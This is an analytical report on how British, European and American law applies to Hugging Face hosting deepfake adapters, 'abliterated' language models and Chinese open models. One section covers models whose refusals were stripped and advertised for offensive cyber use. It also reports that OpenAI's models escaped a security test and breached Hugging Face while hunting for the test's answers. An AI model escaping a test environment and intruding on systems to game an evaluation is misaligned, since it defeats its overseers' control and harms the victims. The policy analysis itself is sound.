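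The Act also creates an offence covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence covers possession as well as supply, so a host could be at risk for having such a tool on its servers even if nobody downloaded it. The same protection applies to hosts that didn't know about the tool and act promptly when they find out. The offence had not taken effect by late August 2026.

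According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, another new offence covers running, coding or moderating a website with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse. A general host like Hugging Face has no such intent.

Both offences for tools cover British citizens and companies that act abroad, but the Act does not extend them to American companies in the same way. Prosecutors would have to argue that Hugging Face supplies a file in England when someone in London downloads it, even if the server is in Virginia. That argument is plausible, but a host with no British subsidiary could contest it. If the company committed the offence, a director who consented to it or knowingly let it happen would also be guilty.

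### The Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can enforce the Online Safety Act 2023 against a foreign platform that has many British users or targets the British market. It can also act against a foreign platform that is accessible in Britain and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. The law applies regardless of where the uploader lives. Civitai blocked British visitors to avoid the costs of complying with it.

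The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, remove such content once they know about it, and give users a way to report it. It defines illegal content in terms of words, images, speech and sounds. A sample picture on a model's page clearly fits that definition, but it isn't clear that a file of model weights does, because it is a list of numbers.

A stricter duty has applied since June 29, 2026. When someone reports an intimate image of themselves that a user shared without their consent, the platform must take it down within 48 hours, along with any copies it identifies. If an actress reported a sample nude on the page of an adapter that reproduces her likeness, Hugging Face would have to delete the image but could leave the adapter up. The criminal offence of supplying a tool covers the adapter, but police and prosecutors enforce that offence, not Ofcom.

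Ministers can also extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services". The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines these as internet services that can generate content with AI, even if only part of the service can. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that this includes chatbots. Hugging Face would fall within the definition because its Spaces can run AI models, but a site that only stored files would not. Any extension to foreign services must use the Online Safety Act's test of links to Britain. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by December 31, 2026, unless it has put forward draft rules by then.

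### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers those that make child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the bans apply only from December 2.

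A developer breaks the law by releasing a system intended to make such material. Releasing an ordinary image editor can also break the law if it foreseeably and repeatedly makes such images without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. The seven models that complied with the "topless" prompt may be examples. Bouchaud and Semenzin draw no legal conclusions from their test, and one prompt on one picture would not prove a violation.

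For open models, the safeguards a developer needs depend largely on what counts as a significant technical change. The few Spaces that check their output typically use a function called SafetyChecker, which comes with the Stable Diffusion image models. Anyone who has the code can delete the line that calls it. If regulators treat that as a minor change, a developer would need safeguards that are harder to remove, such as keeping nude pictures out of the training data. The regulation's introductory text lists data cleaning as a possible measure. Under that text, authorities should also consider how a developer distributes a system, including open-source release, when they judge what the developer must do about people who get around the safeguards.

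The ban on releasing a system probably doesn't apply to a platform that only stores files. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act defines a "provider" as someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name, even for free. It defines "placing on the market" as making a system available in the EU for the first time. Both definitions fit the uploader better than Hugging Face. An adapter on its own also may not be an "AI system", because it produces nothing without a base model.

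The builder of a Space is likewise a more natural "provider" than Hugging Face, unless Hugging Face offers the application under its own name. But authorities could still turn to the host, because EU product law, which also applies to AI systems, lets them order a website to remove content about a dangerous product when nothing else would work. A Space is an easier target for such an order than a stored file, because the application stops working for everyone once Hugging Face switches it off.

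The AI Act's ban on use covers "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore falls outside the Act, though national criminal law may apply. Euronews (2026) describes the ban too broadly when it says the ban is also aimed at users who create fake intimate images.

### The Digital Services Act

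Most EU requirements for hosts come from the Digital Services Act, which covers any platform that offers its service in the EU. A host isn't liable for illegal material a user uploads if it doesn't know about the material and quickly removes it or disables access once it finds out. The AI Act leaves this protection in place. As in Britain, the protection applies to storage, so it may not cover everything a Space does.

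The law also requires hosts to let anyone report illegal material. If a report is precise enough for a careful host to see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the law treats the host as knowing about it. A report that links to an adapter and shows that it makes nudes of a named woman could meet that standard, but a general complaint about "deepfake tools on your site" would not. A host that removes something must give the uploader reasons, and larger platforms must also let the uploader challenge the decision.

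EU governments can't force a host to monitor everything that users upload. Hugging Face could voluntarily run a detector like the one from AI Forensics, and it would not lose its protection from liability just for doing so. But it would then have to act on whatever the detector found.

Platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks that their service creates, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits, under the supervision of the European Commission. It is unclear whether Hugging Face reaches this threshold. It has about 18 million registered users worldwide, but the law also counts visitors without an account. If it does, the Commission could ask it to explain how it deals with the risk from Spaces as a whole, instead of waiting for reports about individual ones.

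### Open-weight general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models. The Act exempts models with published weights and a free and open-source licence from some duties, unless they have "systemic risk". All models with systemic risk carry additional duties. By default, a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule and the Chinese draft.

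| Duty of the developer | Open model below the threshold | Open model above it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for following copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
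| Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | No | Yes |

The largest open models are probably above the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters per token, so training it on more than about 16 trillion tokens would pass 10²⁵ operations, and developers often train large models on more than that. Its licence may also be too restrictive for the exemption, because it requires some large companies to sign an agreement before using the model commercially.

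None of these duties falls on hosts, so Hugging Face doesn't have to check whether a developer has published a summary of its training data before accepting an upload. The exemption also doesn't help a developer whose application makes fake nudes, because the AI Act's bans apply to open-source systems too.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it asked Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot could delete its own upload from Hugging Face, but not the copies and derivatives that others had uploaded. Moonshot could also refuse, and the Commission might find it hard to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe.

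The Commission would then have a strong reason to turn to Hugging Face, the host, which has an office in Paris. The power to restrict a general-purpose model is written for developers, so the Commission would need another legal basis for acting against the company. It could try the Digital Services Act, which defines illegal content to include material that breaks EU law because of an activity connected with it. A regulator could report every copy of Kimi K3 on that basis, and Hugging Face would risk losing its protection from liability if it kept them. The company could reply that storing a copy isn't the same as releasing the model, and a court would probably have to decide.

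### A British order about a file from Brazil

Suppose someone in Brazil uses Hugging Face to share an adapter that makes nude images of a British newsreader. About 1,000 people download it each month, 100 of them in Britain. Ofcom orders Hugging Face to remove it.

An order about a single file would be unusual, because Ofcom mostly regulates a platform's systems, such as how it handles reports. Ofcom would more likely find that Hugging Face had broken a duty and list the steps the company must take to comply. The uploader's location wouldn't matter, since the Online Safety Act applies to the platform. The British criminal offence is less likely to apply to the uploader, who isn't British and acted entirely in Brazil.

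Hugging Face could comply by deleting the file for everyone. This would be the easiest choice in this case, because its policy already forbids nonconsensual sexual content. If 60% of the people who lost access found another copy, as in the first section's example, monthly downloads would fall by 400, including 40 in Britain.

**Geo-blocking.** The company could instead hide the file only from British visitors, which would make more sense if it wanted to keep the file. At the same rate of displacement, British downloads would fall by 40, but the 900 people elsewhere would be unaffected, so total downloads would fall by 4% instead of 40%. The real drop would probably be even smaller, because using a VPN is easier than finding a renamed copy. The newsreader would gain very little, since an image made in Texas can reach her colleagues in minutes. It is also unclear whether a block limited to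 Britain would count as disabling access under the new criminal law.

Ofcom can fine a company that refuses to comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Transformer reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face had passed $100 million in annualised revenue. A tenth of that is about $10 million, so the £18 million limit would apply. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, could face a much larger fine if Ofcom held it jointly responsible.

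Collecting the money would be difficult because American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information, and 4chan's lawyers said the forum would not pay. But Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment or advertising companies to stop serving a platform, or to order internet providers to block it. Blocking Hugging Face would cut British companies and universities off from more than 3 million models because of one adapter, so a court might well find a block disproportionate.

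Hugging Face could appeal Ofcom's decision to the Upper Tribunal, a British court. Its best argument might be that a file of weights isn't illegal content as the Online Safety Act defines it. Even if it won, the police could still treat the adapter as a tool for making fake nudes, and Ofcom's letters would show that the company knew about it. Hugging Face could also sue in the United States, where the law gives hosts broad protection for what their users upload. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom there in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech. A win in an American court could protect Hugging Face's assets in the United States, but it wouldn't stop a British court from ordering British companies to cut off the platform.

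## Hugging Face and models with their safety training removed

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a bomb. Other people remove this safety training from open-weight models and upload the results, usually labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". The British and European bans on deepfake tools cover programs that make sexual images. Neither generally forbids publishing these language models, so Hugging Face largely decides for itself whether to host them.

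### The GPT-4chan decision

Hugging Face faced a similar question in June 2022 over GPT-4chan, a model that Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a hateful forum and then let post tens of thousands of messages there. KCramer opened a public discussion on the model's page, *Decision to Post*, with a complaint. In that discussion, Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but defended hosting the model. He thought it could help researchers study text already in other models' training data. The model had also outscored GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, which he took as a sign of flaws in the test.

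Earlier in the discussion, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, argued that anyone who wanted the model should have to register, describe their research and sign an agreement, as researchers do for some medical data. Kilcher responded by asking her to name one concrete harm that other free models couldn't also cause.

On June 7, Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting downloads, after people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022). The restriction soon blocked someone who wanted the model for research, and another user replied to them in a discussion with a link to a full copy on the Internet Archive.

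### Transformer's investigation

In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", about 0.2% of the models on the site, according to Stokel-Walker's investigation for Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

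In early October Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for attacks. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site in November:

| Model | How the uploader described it | Status in November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 version | "Abliterated for offensive cyber" | Removed |
| Another GLM-5.3 version, same uploader | Abliterated, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests | Available to anyone who accepted conditions |
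| Kimi K3.1 version, same uploader | "Unrestricted" | Available |
| GLM-5.3 version, different uploader | "Built for offensive cybersecurity" | Available |

The last uploader also claimed that the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Transformer's question about why it had removed one model and not the others.

### What the content policy forbids

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the policy as of May 2026. The policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker described the same prohibitions in November.

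A model seems to break both rules if its uploader advertises it for attacks and claims that it writes ransomware. A general model that has only lost its safety training is harder to classify, because the person who modified it may have had no particular use in mind. The October removal fits a policy of judging models by their advertising. GitHub's rules similarly list marketing among the factors it considers for AI tools that make fake media. But an uploader can get around such a policy by changing the model's name.

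Advertising doesn't explain why the last model in the table stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion in that repository, which may discourage some people from reporting.

Another part of the policy could cover far more models. According to ConductAtlas, before users upload content that someone could use to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, they must take steps to reduce that risk. Removing a model's refusals increases it. If Hugging Face applied this rule strictly, it could probably remove most of the 6,500 models without writing a new rule.

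### The dispute over stricter removal

Critics of the current approach point to how capable the models have become. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safety training complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in such findings. A 12% success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success, although real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that fails on one vulnerability may keep failing on it.

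Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to distributing the finished models to everyone. In April, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models by a research centre that the Department of Homeland Security supports, Michigan Public reports.

Defenders answer that security researchers need models that will imitate an attacker. Police may also use them to simulate terrorist plots, according to a scientist at the same research centre. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, argues that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* notes that some security firms find such models valuable for testing defences, while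 others prefer to fine-tune ordinary models.

### GLM 5.2 and the July breach

The defenders' best-known example is Hugging Face's own investigation of its July 2026 breach. The intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped a security test and were looking for its answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack lasted from July 9 to July 13.

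Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used it to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials in hours rather than the usual days.

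The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that the episode was a "clear example" of open models making defence easier. Delangue told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

This is good evidence for open weights but weak evidence for hosting abliterated models, because Hugging Face did not use one. It used Nvidia's compressed copy of GLM 5.2, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out. Hugging Face could have done the same analysis even if it had deleted every abliterated model on its site the week before.

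A defender of abliterated models could reply that GLM 5.2 cooperated because its safeguards were already weak. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". If Z.ai's next models refuse as often as Anthropic's, investigators may need abliterated versions.

They could also apply for vetted access, in which a company gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive by late June. Hugging Face, a well-known company with a security team, would have been a strong applicant. Its disclosure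 doesn't mention whether it applied.

Vetted access to a model on someone else's servers would have solved only part of the problem, because Hugging Face also valued keeping the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its own machines, which required a copy of the weights. A developer could let vetted users download a copy, but any of them could leak it, as happened with LLaMA.

The time needed for vetting matters less than Delangue's remark suggests. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident", and a company that does this could also apply for access in advance. Small companies might not qualify, but many of them couldn't run GLM 5.2 in an emergency either. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, argues that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business, but that the switch still delayed its response.

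### How quickly a deleted model can return

Volunteers who wanted to restore the models of real people that Civitai banned had to save or remake a separate file for each person. Abliterated models are easier to replace because one automated method works on many base models. Michigan Public reports that the process can take as little as a few minutes. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Gizmodo reports that by the end of September, an American start-up called Abliteration had launched a version without many of the usual safeguards.

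Hugging Face can't do much to limit the supply of models with their safety training removed while it hosts the originals, because people can download those and modify them. Deleting GLM-5.3 itself would deprive ordinary users of it, and people who already had the file could still modify it. The largest models are a partial exception because modifying a file of more than a terabyte takes expensive hardware, but a group that can afford to run such a model can probably afford to modify it.

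Weidmann is preparing to keep his tool available if platforms remove abliterated models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should strengthen their defences instead.

### Convenience and casual misuse

The reply to Lawfare is that most people who misuse a model aren't determined. Suppose 1,000 people a month download uncensored models small enough for a laptop, 50 of them for a serious criminal purpose, and Hugging Face then deletes the models. If 40% of the other 950 users and 48 of the 50 criminals find a copy elsewhere, downloads fall by 57%, but the number of criminals downloading a model falls by only 4%.

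Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. A casual user can do real harm by using a small model to write threats or plan violence. Michigan Public describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Making such models harder to find might discourage some people like this.

The argument is weaker for hacking. The models most useful for attacks are too large for casual users to run at home, so they need an inference provider. Abliteration lets customers use its version of GLM-5.3 in a browser, which is easier than downloading the file from Hugging Face. SC Media reported that the service had no robust identity checks at launch. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, proposes extending safety obligations to inference providers. For the largest models,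 that would probably reduce casual misuse more than deleting files would.

Removing models from Hugging Face is also a poor way to stop criminal services. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes criminals running malicious services on them. The operator needs to download a model only once, and customers never have to visit Hugging Face.

### Verified uploaders and gated downloads

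Hugging Face could make these models harder to find without deleting them. Its policy allows "unranking", according to ConductAtlas, and the company lists reduced visibility among its options for high-risk models. Fewer people would then come across the models by accident, but a researcher with the address could still download them.

A gate in front of the download could do more, depending on what it requires. The gate on the remaining GLM-5.3 version from the uploader in the October case only requires visitors to accept conditions. Oakden-Rayner's proposal would require someone to read applications. If a model drew 1,000 applications a month and each took ten minutes to review, the work would take 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Reviewers under that pressure would probably favour applicants from universities and known companies over an independent researcher with a good project but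 no institutional email address.

Platforms could instead let only verified members publish models, which would make it harder for banned uploaders to return under new anonymous accounts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, discussed the idea after a series of break-ins at AI platforms. According to Clubic, a French technology site, she fears that open source will become more closed just as it has won wide public support. Independent researchers and hobbyists would find it harder to take part. Hugging Face has expanded its monitoring instead, though Solaiman admits that not every platform can afford to.

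Identity verification would also do little about a model whose uploader is willing to be identified. Abliteration is a registered business that advertises what it sells, so a platform that wanted to exclude its models would still need a rule against them.

Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai gave vetted security partners about two weeks to look for weaknesses in GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. But it conceded that it couldn't control how people modified the model afterward, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

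### What malware screening can and can't do

Anyone who downloads a model from a stranger risks malware, whether the model is "uncensored" or ordinary. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI release among Hugging Face's top trending repositories. The fake contained a program that stole information from Windows computers. Its page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Automated downloads may have inflated that number.

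In February 2025 another security company found two malicious models in a file format that can run code when someone opens it. CNCF's *nullifAI* records that Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report, and that developers improved the tool that scans for such threats. The Next Web (2026) still judged that the problem of malicious models had grown since 2024.

Malware is relatively easy to screen for because its code does something suspicious and few legitimate users want it. An abliterated model may contain no malicious code. A scanner could search for words such as "uncensored", but uploaders could drop those words, as the people who copied Civitai's models did.

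A better check would run each model on a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. Users add roughly 6,600 repositories a day to Hugging Face, so testing everything would be expensive. The company could test only models that reach, say, 1,000 downloads. This would find popular models with misleading names, but a moderator couldn't tell from a low refusal rate whether a model's users were criminals or people investigating a breach.

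## US proposals to restrict Chinese models through their hosts

Hugging Face mostly sets its own rules on uncensored models, but since 2025 officials in Washington have considered deciding whether American hosts may carry Chinese models. Their ideas ranged from a public warning to making hosts pay for any security breach that a Chinese model caused. By early December 2026 the government had adopted none of the measures that would bind hosts, but it had ordered federal agencies to stop using one Chinese company's products and made it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent chips for training.

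### Four measures dropped in 2025

Nearly everything known about the first round of proposals comes from Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources. One source, described as close to the administration, told Axios about three measures. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using the laboratories' models. The White House considered an executive order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.

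A second unnamed source described the fourth measure, draft rules that Commerce circulated in the summer of 2025 and that would have used its supply chain powers against Chinese open models. According to Axios, officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four measures. No draft seems to have become public, so it is unclear whether "host" in the hosting order meant a site that stores files, a company that runs models, or both. The order's effect would have depended on that definition.

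The Entity List idea came back in June 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Kimi K3 and the retreat

On July 14, an unnamed senior White House official signalled that executive action on Chinese open models was still possible, according to Semafor. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two days later. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. He also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand.

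Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports. Moonshot denies the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who also doubted it because Fable 5 had probably come out too late to contribute to K3's training. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3 came out.

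The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report on what happened next inside the administration. The report again relies mostly on unnamed officials. Five people told the newspaper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. By August the administration had backed off and was focusing on making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected nothing severe before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

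In August, the White House also finished a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit powerful closed models for review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the document states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so this wording also relies on Axios. A voluntary, unpublished framework would give Hugging Face little protection anyway. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that officials were still negotiating separate restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

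### The position in December

The government has since preferred to pressure the users and developers of Chinese models. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no company had been added to the Entity List because of the distillation allegations.

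In November, three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that its customer service agent runs on Qwen, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries the Reuters story. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

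Two days after the Reuters report, two Republican House committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy, though much of their use was hard to track. The recommendations would bar the models from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

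The chairmen compare these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison fits a company that has built its own product on a Chinese model, but it fits much less well for a company that rents one from an inference provider, because switching models may take only a few lines of code and some testing.

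The strongest action so far is a Commerce rule that took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". By the usual way of counting, that is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

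The rule places no requirements on Hugging Face, but it could reduce the supply of Chinese models more than deleting files would, because a model that is never trained cannot be copied. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites unnamed sources who told Reuters that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to early 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, so their delays may be shorter.

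### What each measure would require

The five measures that officials have discussed would place very different demands on a site that stores files and a company that runs models:

| Measure | File host | Inference provider |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Listing of a developer | Keep the files, but get a licence before sending the developer unpublished software or technology | Keep running the model, with the same limit |
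| Financial sanctions on a developer | Close its account and stop serving it | End contracts with it and payments to it |
| Supply-chain rule | Remove whatever models the rule covers | Stop selling access to them |
| Security advisory | Nothing | Nothing, though customers may ask questions |
| Security guarantee with liability | Vouch for each Chinese model or delete it | Test, insure or drop each model |

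### Whether an Entity Listing would cut off access

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that listing a Chinese laboratory restricts exports to that company but doesn't stop anyone in the United States from downloading a public model. When someone in Ohio downloads Kimi K3, nothing goes to Moonshot. Export rules also exclude published software. Axios has reported several times that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", which is mostly wrong as a description of the law.

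Zhipu's experience supports Stout's argument. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face was hosting Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and using it to investigate a breach of its own systems. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf had built Zhipu's models into their products.

Axios's account is more accurate for a model developer's own website and API. If Moonshot were on the list, a programmer who pasted an employer's unpublished code into its app could be making an export that needs a licence, because the code would go to a Chinese company. Pasting the same code into a copy of K3 on an American company's server in Virginia would send nothing to Moonshot, so a listing could push users towards American inference providers.

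Some companies might drop Moonshot's models anyway, out of caution. GitHub deleted more than the law required after the Tornado Cash sanctions, and a bank's lawyers may not care much about the difference between an import and an export. The Zhipu listing doesn't seem to have made coding companies drop Zhipu's models, but they are probably less cautious than banks.

### Sanctions and informational materials

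Financial sanctions would go further than export controls, because they also cover services and payments. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Hugging Face could no longer give it an account or sell it storage. It would be less clear what Hugging Face had to do about copies of Moonshot's models that others had uploaded.

Kimi K3's licence requires larger inference providers to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions would forbid. Small providers need no agreement, so they could continue offering the model more easily. Sanctions would therefore drive K3 off the large clouds first and leave it with the providers that have the least money to spend on security. GLM-5.2's permissive MIT licence requires no such agreement.

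The president would probably impose such sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. IEEPA doesn't let him restrict the import or export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress created this exemption in 1988 for things like books and films, and extended it to any format in 1994. Stout expects the exemption to obstruct any attempt to ban a free model file.

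The best precedent is TikTok. In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to bar American app stores and hosting companies from dealing with the app, and federal judges blocked the restrictions. The government argued that it was regulating business deals, not videos. The judges rejected that argument because IEEPA's exemption for informational materials also bars indirect restrictions.

Model weights differ somewhat from a video, and the government could argue that a model is a machine that people download to do work. No court seems to have decided the question. The Treasury's rules also do not exempt material that doesn't exist yet, so Hugging Face would have a stronger case for keeping Kimi K3 online than for helping Moonshot prepare its next release.

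### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that it considers a risk to American supply chains. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the department could use this power to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs, and gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars if it came from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

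A rule like the one for Kaspersky would name individual laboratories, such as Moonshot, and Hugging Face would have to remove their models. Officials would have to add each new laboratory separately. A rule like the one for cars would cover new Chinese laboratories automatically, but Hugging Face would have to work out where every model came from. Qwen alone has more than 150,000 derivatives, some with missing or wrong labels.

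Kaspersky is an imperfect comparison. Its software had deep access to customers' computers and received regular updates from Russia, whose laws can compel companies to help the intelligence services. Moonshot, by contrast, has no connection to a copy of K3 that runs on someone else's server. A laboratory could in theory train a hidden flaw into a model before release, but the department would need to show that this risk was serious enough to justify restrictions.

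The programme also rests on IEEPA, so a rule against free files would face the same exemption as sanctions. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court. If so, inference providers would be an easier legal target than Hugging Face's file storage. Inference providers also matter more for the largest models, which few people can run themselves.

### A security guarantee, and Section 230

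An advisory would not be binding. The hosting order that the White House considered in 2025 would have done far more, because it would have shifted risk to hosts from customers, who usually bear it now. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

Suppose an inference provider earns $2 million a year from Chinese models and expects a 1% chance each year of a breach that costs $100 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so a large cloud company could accept the liability and still make money. A start-up could not survive the breach and would need insurance. Hugging Face earns nothing directly from a free download, so almost any liability would exceed what it gains by keeping the file, and the order would work much like a ban for file hosts.

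A host's main defence would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which stops courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a bank blamed Hugging Face for a flaw in K3, Hugging Face could answer that Moonshot made the model. An executive order can't repeal that protection because only Congress can change a statute.

Section 230 might not protect a host from claims over its own guarantee that a Chinese model is secure. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to remove fake profiles of her. Section 230 did not block the claim because it concerned Yahoo's own promise.

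Inference providers already have less protection, because the text that K3 produces comes from a computer they operate, and courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers a model's output. Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not protect a host that wilfully violated sanctions.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects Americans who want to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from foreign countries. Hugging Face and its American users have First Amendment rights, although Moonshot, as a company in China, probably does not. Whether distributing model weights counts as speech is unsettled, so they would first have to persuade a court that it does.

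A more recent case favours the government. In 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Congress can therefore impose obligations on hosts directly, without relying on IEEPA.

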